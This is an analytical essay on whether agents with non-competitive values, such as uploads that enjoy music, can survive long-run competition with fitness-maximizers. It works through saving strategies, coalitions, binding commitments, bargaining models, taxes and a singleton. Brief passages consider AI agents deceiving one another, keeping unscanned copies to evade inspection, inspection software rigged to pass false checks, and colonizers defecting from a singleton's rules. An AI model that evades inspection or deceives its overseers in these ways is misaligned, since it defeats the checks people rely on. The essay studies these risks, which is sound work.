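An agent that never leaves its home planet faces the same choice whenever it decides how much to save. Suppose capital returns 5 per cent a year and a fitness-maximizer reinvests the whole return. A eudaemonic agent that spends a fifth of its return on music grows at 4 per cent and falls behind. To keep pace, it would have to reinvest that fifth too and give up the music.

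If the competition stops after 500 years, waiting is much the better choice. The agent that waited is as rich as the maximizer, while the one that spent a fifth on music has less than 1 per cent as much. In the first year after that, the agent that waited can spend about 24 times as much on music as the other spent in all 500 years. But if the competition never stops, the agent that waited never gets any music, while the other had some for as long as it lasted.

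An agent that can't tell which will happen could split itself in two, giving nine tenths of its wealth to a copy that only saves and one tenth to a copy that spends a fifth of its return. The saving copy starts slightly smaller than the maximizers but grows as fast. The other copy falls behind, but it still gets richer and enjoys its music now. The split reduces the agent's long-term stake by a fixed tenth, as a single feast would. It protects the agent if peace never comes, but not against an attack that the music-loving copy is too weak to resist.

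An agent can also wait too long even when it has no rival. Each year of delay adds 5 per cent to what it will eventually have, so an agent that cares equally about all times always has a reason to wait another year. Even if it has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed each year, waiting raises its expected wealth by about 4 per cent a year, yet its chance of lasting 500 years is only about 0.7 per cent. A patient agent therefore needs a rule for when to stop. Shulman's probes have a natural stopping point, since they can turn to welfare when no unclaimed galaxies remain within reach.

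Even then, the Eudaimonians may have to keep up their defences. Suppose they and the Locusts hold equal territory, and the Locusts spend their whole income on attacks. If the Eudaimonians can block each unit of attack with a tenth of a unit of defence, they have nine tenths of their income left for good lives. If they need a full unit, they have nothing left and must go on suppressing their values indefinitely, even though the expansion is over. They could then stop only if something other than their own weapons, such as an enforced agreement, protected them.

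### Values that nobody acts on

Whether unused values persist depends on how an agent stores them. Shulman's instructions are data, and their builders could guard against copying errors as Bostrom's uploads would. But a fault in the code for producing welfare might go unnoticed for billions of years, unlike a fault in the steering code, which would show up when a probe missed its star. The builders could reduce this risk by occasionally running the final instructions in simulation, though this would slow them somewhat. The minds that finally read the instructions would also have to understand them as intended. A command to create happy people would be of little use, for example, if those minds had a different idea of what counts as a person.

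Living minds are harder to protect in this way. A person who gives up music for work may lose the taste for it after thirty years and come to love the work instead. An upload could record its old tastes and restore them later, but only if it still wanted to. By then it may see music as a waste of computing power, which would be Carlsmith's shift towards locust-like values within a single agent.

An agent can have a value it never acts on, just as a glass that nobody ever drops is still fragile because it would break if somebody dropped it. An upload that never plays can still value play, provided it would start playing if it were safe to do so. If it wouldn't play even then, it is better described as having lost the value than as suppressing it.

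Suppressing one's values to survive is worthwhile mainly because the suppression might end. Shulman's probes need not be conscious or enjoy anything. While they travel, the eudaemonic type exists only as instructions for making eudaemonic agents, much as an annual plant may survive the winter only as seed. Billions of years of waiting may be a small loss if the instructions eventually run, but if they never do, the type's survival makes no life in that future better.

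For a conscious worker, permanently suppressing its values could be worse than losing them. An upload that loves music but will never hear any again has a frustrated desire, whereas one that has come to prefer its work at least gets what it wants. Carlsmith thinks any sufficiently intelligent and self-reflective mind may be conscious. If so, a world of tireless competitors might still contain some kind of experience, but any good in that experience would not come from the values they had suppressed.

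The waiting may also do harm. In Hanson's model, a colony at the leading edge that launches a million seeds can expect 999,999 of them to fail. If the control systems needed to steer a seed could suffer, and running out of energy felt to them like starving, the Eudaimonians would have to weigh those deaths against the good lives they hoped to create later.

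## Alliances, binding commitments and enforced rules

Agents that suppress their values to put more resources into defence could suppress them less if their rivals made an agreement and kept it. Such agreements would also make premise 3 of the argument false, because who gets the resource would depend on agents' allies and the rules they live under, as well as on their efficiency.

### Bostrom's reply in steps

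Bostrom expects that in a war over resources, alliances would shift and include agents of different types. Agents of the same type often want the same things, which can make them rivals. An agent choosing allies also has reason to care more about how strong they are and what they want in return than about what they do for pleasure.

He then considers binding commitments, which are promises that others can verify and the maker cannot break. Human allies can always change sides, but an upload might let its future allies scan its mind and alter its motives so that it never wants to leave them. Coalitions bidding for unattached agents at the start of a war could then offer them lasting safety, because no member could change sides after the victory.

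This would save only some eudaemonic agents, but one surviving group is enough to keep the type from extinction. Suppose ten eudaemonic groups choose coalitions independently, and each has an even chance of picking the winner. The chance that all ten pick losers is 1 in 1,024. Extinction would be much more likely if they all joined the same coalition, or if no coalition wanted them.

Coalitions will want agents that can tip the balance. If two coalitions had 45 units of strength each, both would offer a lot to recruit eudaemonic agents with a combined strength of 10 units that belonged to neither side. If one coalition had 60 units and the other 30, those agents couldn't change the outcome, and neither side would have much reason to offer them anything.

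Bostrom does not recommend this route to safety. The war would use up resources on weapons and guards, kill many agents, and prevent collaboration that would benefit both sides. He also assumes that nobody has a weapon that could kill everyone, which he admits is a substantial assumption.

### Three powers of similar strength

To simplify the bargaining, suppose there are only three powers, with strengths 5, 4 and 3, and the weakest is eudaemonic. The side with the larger total always wins, and the winners can remove the losers and take what they have. So any two powers can beat the third.

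In 2008 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed coalitions whose members cannot make binding promises. By their reasoning, the eudaemonic power need not be eliminated first, although it would be if strength alone decided the outcome.

| Pair that forms | Power it removes | What happens next if promises don't bind |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 4 | 3 | 5 removes 4 |
| 5 and 3 | 4 | 5 removes 3 |
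| 4 and 3 | 5 | 4 removes 3 |

If any two of the three powers allied to eliminate the third, the weaker ally could foresee that its partner would turn on it next, so it has reason to refuse the alliance. All three may therefore survive, even if none of them cares what happens to the others.

Great strength can even be a disadvantage. If there is a fourth power with a strength of 10, none of the smaller powers can safely join it, because any that helped it would be at its mercy afterwards. But the smaller powers have a combined strength of 12 and know that they would balance one another once it was gone, so they can unite and remove it.

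This protection depends on the exact strengths. If they were 5, 5 and 3, the two equal powers could remove the third without fearing each other. It also depends on foresight, because a short-sighted power might accept the spoils of the first war without thinking about the second. And real wars are uncertain, so a power of 4 might risk a war with a power of 5.

Unequal growth would eventually upset the balance too. Suppose the two stronger powers grow at 5 per cent a year and the eudaemonic one at 4 per cent. After about 115 years, their strengths are in the ratio 5 to 4 to 1. From then on, the strongest can beat the other two together. A type can therefore lose its protection because its share is falling, even while its total strength is rising.

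### What binding commitments change

If two of the three powers can bind themselves to each other permanently, the weaker partner no longer has to fear the stronger one. Any two can therefore ally safely, and the third loses everything.

Each power then has to find a partner before the others do. Suppose the winning pair will divide all 12 units of resources. The power with a strength of 5 offers an even split to the power with a strength of 4. The eudaemonic power, which would get nothing from that deal, offers the power with a strength of 4 seven units and keeps five. The strongest power can then offer the eudaemonic power six. No division ends the bidding, because every possible pair would need to hold at least 12 units between them, which would require 18 units in total.

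The bidding stops only when two powers sign a binding alliance. Since any two can beat the third, a partner with a strength of 3 is as useful as one with a strength of 5. If each pair is equally likely to ally, the eudaemonic power has a two in three chance of permanent safety and a one in three chance of destruction. Without commitments, all three might have survived. So the ability to make binding commitments, which Bostrom expects to help some eudaemonic agents, can make any particular eudaemonic agent less safe.

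All three powers could also sign a single pact. Two of them gain by excluding the third only if they can seize more than they would lose in the war. If the eudaemonic power holds 3 units and removing it would use up 4, the other two do better to include it.

A pact that only forbids allies from attacking each other doesn't prevent one ally from outgrowing another or creating successors that the pact doesn't bind. A eudaemonic agent that wanted lasting safety would need a pact that also bound those successors and specified who could claim new territory.

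Allies may find it easier to agree on terms when their goals differ. If one wants nearby stars soon and another wants more distant stars later, both can get most of what they want. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), trade or compromise between people with different values is the most likely way to reach a future close to the best achievable, though only under the right conditions.

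But the same essay points out that people with very different outlooks agree on the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for many purposes. Much of that agreement may disappear once everyone has plenty of both and technology lets people pursue exactly what they value. Similarly, allies who all want to survive a war might want incompatible things afterwards, when none of them can leave the alliance.

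### When one power outmatches the rest

If three powers have strengths of 10, 1 and 1, the strongest needs no allies, and the two weak ones cannot stop it even together. A eudaemonic power that is one of the weak two is therefore no use as an ally to either of the others.

*Power Consolidation in Groups* (Papazyan, 2025) models how such differences develop when each player can invest in more power and the costs are convex, rising ever more steeply the faster a player tries to gain it. Three closely matched players all have strong reasons to invest, and the rising costs stop any of them from pulling ahead, so power stays shared. If one player is much stronger than the rest, the weaker ones have little incentive to invest because catching up would cost too much. The leader gains power faster than they do, and the group moves towards dictatorship. A eudaemonic power that started with a strength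 of 3 against 5 and 4 would therefore have better prospects than one that started with 1 against 10, as long as it kept investing.

A weak agent might still protect itself by making a binding threat to destroy everything it owns if anyone attacks, which would leave an attacker nothing to win. The threat would not work against rivals with locust-like values, who cannot be bargained with because they have no further use for what they take. A strong rival could also commit first to attacking whatever the consequences, and the weak agent would then gain nothing from its threat.

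### The paradox of power

So far, each power's strength has been fixed. But contestants also choose how much of their resources to spend on fighting, and the poorer side often has reason to spend a larger share. Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer or smaller contestants therefore often improve their position relative to richer ones. He used the idea to explain, among other things, why political struggles often redistribute income from rich to poor.

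In a simple model of this kind, two sides divide their resources between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pot, and their shares of the pot depend on how much each spends on fighting:

share of A / share of B = (fighting by A / fighting by B)^m

The exponent m measures how decisive the conflict is. A side that puts twice as much into fighting as its rival gets a share twice as large if m is 1, and sixteen times as large if m is 4.

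Suppose the eudaemonic agents start with 10 units and the fitness-maximizers with 90, each unit spent on production yields one unit of output, and each side makes its best choice given what the other does.

| Decisiveness (m) | Fighting by eudaemonic agents | Fighting by maximizers | Total output | Eudaemonic agents' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.6 | 68.4 | 21.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 19.2 | 70.8 | 4.8 |

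In both cases the eudaemonic agents spend everything on fighting. When m is 1, they more than double what they started with and take almost a third of the output. The maximizers could fight harder, but each further unit they put into fighting would lose them more in production than it won back. When m is 4, the maximizers' advantage in fighting matters much more, and the eudaemonic agents' share falls to 7 per cent. This fits Hirshleifer's condition that the richer side gains relative to the poorer only when conflict is decisive enough.

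Differences in productivity can have a similar effect. Suppose each side starts with 50 units, m is 1, and the maximizers produce two units of output per unit of resources while the eudaemonic agents produce one. In peace, the eudaemonic agents would make 50 of the 150 units of output. In conflict, they put about 31 units into fighting and the maximizers about 22, because the less productive side gives up less output for each unit it diverts. Total output falls to 75, and the eudaemonic agents take 44 of it.

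In the example, resources flow to the less productive eudaemonic agents, whereas Bostrom expected them to flow to the more productive side. The eudaemonic agents still end up with less than the 50 units they would have had in peace. The result assumes that both sides fight equally well with the same resources. Maximizers could reverse it by using their higher output to develop better weapons.

How reassuring this is for eudaemonic agents depends mainly on the kind of conflict. In a long series of thefts and lawsuits, spending a little more may win only a little more. A war in which the winner seizes everything is far more decisive, and a single defeat leaves the loser with nothing. Even in the less decisive case, eudaemonic agents spend all their own resources on fighting and can enjoy only what they take.

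### Promises from a side that is growing stronger

Fighting destroys things that both sides want, so both would usually do better to agree on the likely result and divide the resources without a war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there are settlements that rational states would both prefer to a risky and destructive fight. For example, suppose two powers dispute 100 units, the stronger has a 60 per cent chance of winning them all, and each would lose 10 units in a war whoever won. The stronger expects to gain 50 units from fighting and the weaker expects 30, so any settlement that gives the stronger between 50 and 70 units is better for both than war.

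Assadi, drawing on Fearon, gives two main reasons why rational powers might still fail to settle. First, they may disagree about their chances because each has information that it can't safely reveal. If the stronger power privately believed that its chance was 85 per cent, it would demand at least 75 units, and the weaker one would refuse. Second, one of them may be unable to commit to keeping the agreement.

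Eudaemonic agents that grow more slowly than their rivals would face the second problem. Suppose they are stronger today, and the disputed resource will yield 100 units in this age and 100 in the next. If they fight now, they have an 80 per cent chance of winning everything. War destroys a tenth of the total, so they can expect 144 units. By the next age, their chance of winning would fall to 20 per cent.

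Their rivals can offer them at most all 100 of the present units and a promise about the next age. But by then the rivals could expect 72 units from a war, so they would concede no more than 28. The eudaemonic agents can therefore expect at most 128 units from peace, and they do better to fight while they are still strong. A binding promise would have helped both sides. If the rivals could have guaranteed the eudaemonic agents 150 of the 200 units, the rivals would have kept 50, compared with an expected 36 from the war.

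*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) describes this mechanism in general terms. A temporarily weak side has to promise its opponent at least as much as the opponent could get by using its power now. If the balance of power then shifts far and fast enough, the side that was weak will want to break the promise. Its opponent foresees this and acts while it still can. A rising power has this problem even if it sincerely wants to give a guarantee, because both sides know the guarantee will be worthless once that power is dominant (*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Political Violence at a Glance).

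Whether war is worthwhile depends heavily on the speed of the shift. If the eudaemonic agents' chance of winning fell only from 80 to 60 per cent, they could expect at least 54 units in the next age, and peace could give them 154 in all. When two equally wealthy types grow at 4 and 5 per cent, the slower one loses only about a quarter of a percentage point of its share in the first year, which would seldom justify a destructive war. Uploads that could double their numbers in a day might cause a much faster shift.

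Powell finds the same mechanism behind other kinds of war, including wars over things that affect future bargaining power. Territory is one example for Bostrom's agents. Assadi imagines two countries that agree to give the stronger one 60 per cent of the disputed resources. Controlling them makes that country even stronger, and it may then demand more. A eudaemonic power might lose everything through a series of settlements, each better than fighting at the time.

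The same reasoning gives the slower type a motive to attack first. If eudaemonic agents start out stronger and expect to lose that advantage, they might try to destroy the fitness-maximizers while they can. The more efficient type could then go extinct.

### Making promises binding

Besides scanning minds, agents might bind themselves by putting down deposits. Assadi mentions a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues for countries that sign environmental treaties to deposit large sums in advance, which they would lose if they broke the treaty. Peace treaties could work the same way. A power that would gain 30 units by breaking a treaty has reason to keep it if it would lose a deposit of 40. But someone has to hold the deposit, and it would not deter a power that expected to conquer the holder as well.

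Rivals might also jointly build what Assadi calls treaty bots, robots designed to enforce an agreement on their makers. Each side would have to check that the other hadn't secretly altered the design. This can be hard, as a programming competition in 2015 showed. Contestants had to write warhead-inspection software that looked honest but could be fooled. The winning program could change the amount of data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material passed as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

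Assadi doubts that advanced AI systems will avoid these difficulties, as some writers expect, by showing one another their code and altering themselves to keep their promises. If such systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more about their own motives from their code than we learn about ours from our brains. He thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will make agents more transparent, since it may also make them better at deceiving one another.

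An upload that submitted to a scan could keep an unscanned copy elsewhere, so its allies would need to inspect its computers as well as its mind. The eudaemonic agents in the winning coalition would be safe only if their allies had accepted equally thorough inspections, and a strong ally might see no reason to accept them.

### Rules that change which type is fitter

Laws can change which type is fitter without making either type better at anything. In the earlier example of capital that returns 5 per cent a year, fitness-maximizers grow at 5 per cent and music-loving eudaemonic agents at 4. A tax of one fifth on the maximizers' return would reduce their growth to 4 per cent and stop the eudaemonic share from falling.

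The tax could be lower if the eudaemonic agents received the revenue and reinvested it. If the two types were equally wealthy, a tax of 10 per cent on the maximizers' return would be enough. If the eudaemonic agents held a tenth of all wealth, the rate would need to be 2 per cent, and both types would grow at 4.9 per cent. If the rate were fixed at 2 per cent, the eudaemonic share would tend to recover whenever it fell below a tenth, because the revenue would be larger relative to the recipients' wealth. However, the collectors would have to tell the two types apart, since fitness-maximizers would gain by posing as eudaemonic agents.

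Bostrom prefers taxes and subsidies to a ban on outsourcing. Suppose an upload can do its own accounts for 100 units or hire a module for 60, and can write its own letters for 100 or hire a module for 95. A 10 per cent tax would raise the hiring prices to 66 and 104.5. The upload would still outsource its accounts, where the saving is large, but write its own letters. Under a ban, it would lose both savings. He would keep outright bans for the most dangerous types.

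Bostrom doubts that a free market could sustain eudaemonic lives without a subsidy, even though people who value such lives can pay for them and governments don't usually tax investment to encourage people to enjoy themselves now. He gives three reasons: stronger agents may rob weaker ones or take the unclaimed territory of space, eudaemonic values may drift, and too few people may pay for a public good. Secure property rights would prevent only the robbery of existing owners.

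Rules can also change what people value. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the American government. Forethought reports that most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A society that rewarded play and friendship might similarly produce more agents that cared about them. But a government could also use rewards and pressure to suppress a eudaemonic way of life.

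### Why Bostrom turns to a singleton

A country that adopted such taxes alone would tend to fall behind countries that did not, because selection would then act among countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, which has no outside competitors, could keep such rules in place.

How fast this would happen depends on how much the rules slow growth. Suppose a rival grows at 5 per cent a year, while a power whose members are all eudaemonic grows at 4 per cent. The rival would double in size relative to that power in about 72 years. If the power instead kept a eudaemonic minority with a tenth of its wealth, it would grow at 4.9 per cent, and the doubling would take about 730 years. A small protected minority might therefore last a long time even without a singleton, particularly if powers seldom went to war. Bostrom warns, though, that the long run might be short for uploads that can be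 copied quickly.

He defines a singleton broadly enough to include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an extremely capable and benevolent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a widely shared moral code with a means of enforcement. The permanent coalition that might win his imagined war would also be a kind of singleton, so he thinks it would be better to create one without the war.

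Besides having no outside rivals, the singleton would have to prevent agents within it from growing strong enough to overthrow its constitution. It could allow experiments and intervene if one turned out badly. It could also protect the eudaemonic type without eliminating every agent with other goals, by subsidizing that type, enforcing its property rights, or limiting what other types may own.

Enforcing laws between distant stars would be harder. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could give all its colonizers a basic desire to obey its laws and require them to pass that desire on to their successors. Better technology would allow stricter checks, so the risk of defection would approach zero. The risk would have to fall fast enough to keep the total across all generations small. At a constant one in a million per generation, the chance that nobody had defected after a million generations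 would be only about 37 per cent. If the risk started at one in a million and halved each generation, the total risk would never exceed two in a million. A singleton could also delay large-scale colonization until its checks were good enough.

### Coordination and defence without a world government

Assadi gives three conditions for avoiding an evolutionary future. A world government could forbid practices that are advantageous but harmful. Strong coordination among many powers could achieve the same without a central authority. Finally, if defence had a strong advantage over attack, each power could ignore its competitors.

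In the 1970s, fishers in the Turkish town of Alanya coordinated by limiting the number of licences, dividing the fishing area into numbered places, and drawing lots for them. Every day each fisher moved along by one place, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Assadi's larger example is the worldwide agreement to limit chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Powers might similarly agree to tax their fitness-maximizers at the same rate. But each would gain a little by secretly taxing at a lower rate, and an extra tenth of a percentage point of growth is harder to notice than a fisher using the wrong place.

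A stable agreement among all the leading powers would count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition. The two writers therefore differ less about coordination than their terms suggest. Their important difference is about defence, which could protect an inefficient power even while the world remained divided.

Distance may have protected the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean. Farmers displaced foragers from good farmland on the continents, but for a long time they had no ships that could reach the most remote islands. In the far future, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can affect another. Modern weapons can also make up for a small economy. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it could fire at Seoul give it far more influence than its economy alone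 would.

The islanders' protection ended when others built better ships, and a eudaemonic power could lose its advantage just as unexpectedly. Strong defences would also not protect it from fitness-maximizers who arose within its borders, so it would still need laws to control them. But it could keep those laws without worrying that a more productive neighbour would conquer it.

Assadi treats the possibilities as a chain of probabilities. If competition shapes the future whenever all three conditions fail, the chance of an evolutionary future, assuming humanity survives that long, is at least

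P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither of the others)

For example, if the three probabilities were 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the chance would be at least 21 per cent. Bringing this lower bound below 1 per cent would take about 80 per cent confidence at each step that the condition would hold. Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility, and does not defend any particular figures. This is not an estimate of the chance that eudaemonic agents die out, because an evolutionary future could still include them.

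### The dangers of a single power

A power strong enough to protect eudaemonic agents everywhere could also oppress or destroy them. Bostrom admits that a singleton might reduce some risks while increasing the risk of a permanent worldwide tyranny. A singleton also doesn't have to favour the eudaemonic type. If fitness-maximizers won the war and bound themselves to one another, they would be just as free from competition, and eudaemonic agents would have nowhere to escape.

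Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why such a tyranny might be unusually stable. Its rulers would have no freer country to compare themselves with. They could let the economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone, and might even prefer to, since avoiding all change is easier than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime. The competition that disadvantages eudaemonic states also disadvantages badly governed ones, and a singleton would remove both pressures.

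Hanson suspects that a world government would decay, because organisms age and he sees something similar in firms, legal systems and software. Without competitors to replace it, the government might keep declining. Assadi adds that even if a world government lasted a million years, that would be a tiny fraction of the time the Earth will remain habitable. After it broke up, selection among the successor states could begin again.

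In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson also doubts that an immortal ruler would keep the same values. Cities, nations and firms can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. He is more worried about central powers that limit competition to protect good values. Competition might eventually make everyone's values alike, but he guesses that a power with authority to regulate it would make them alike much sooner. MacAskill wants time for moral debate before anyone makes irreversible choices, but Hanson thinks he underestimates how dangerous the institutions securing that time could be.

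Even a well-governed singleton might eventually face outside competitors. Hanson expects that any power dominating Earth's civilization would meet expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years. Assadi notes that the problem of competition will return each time civilizations from different planets meet, though he leaves it aside. A billion years would be a long reprieve for the eudaemonic agents, but if the aliens had spent nothing on pleasure during that time, the singleton would need strong defences or something to offer them.
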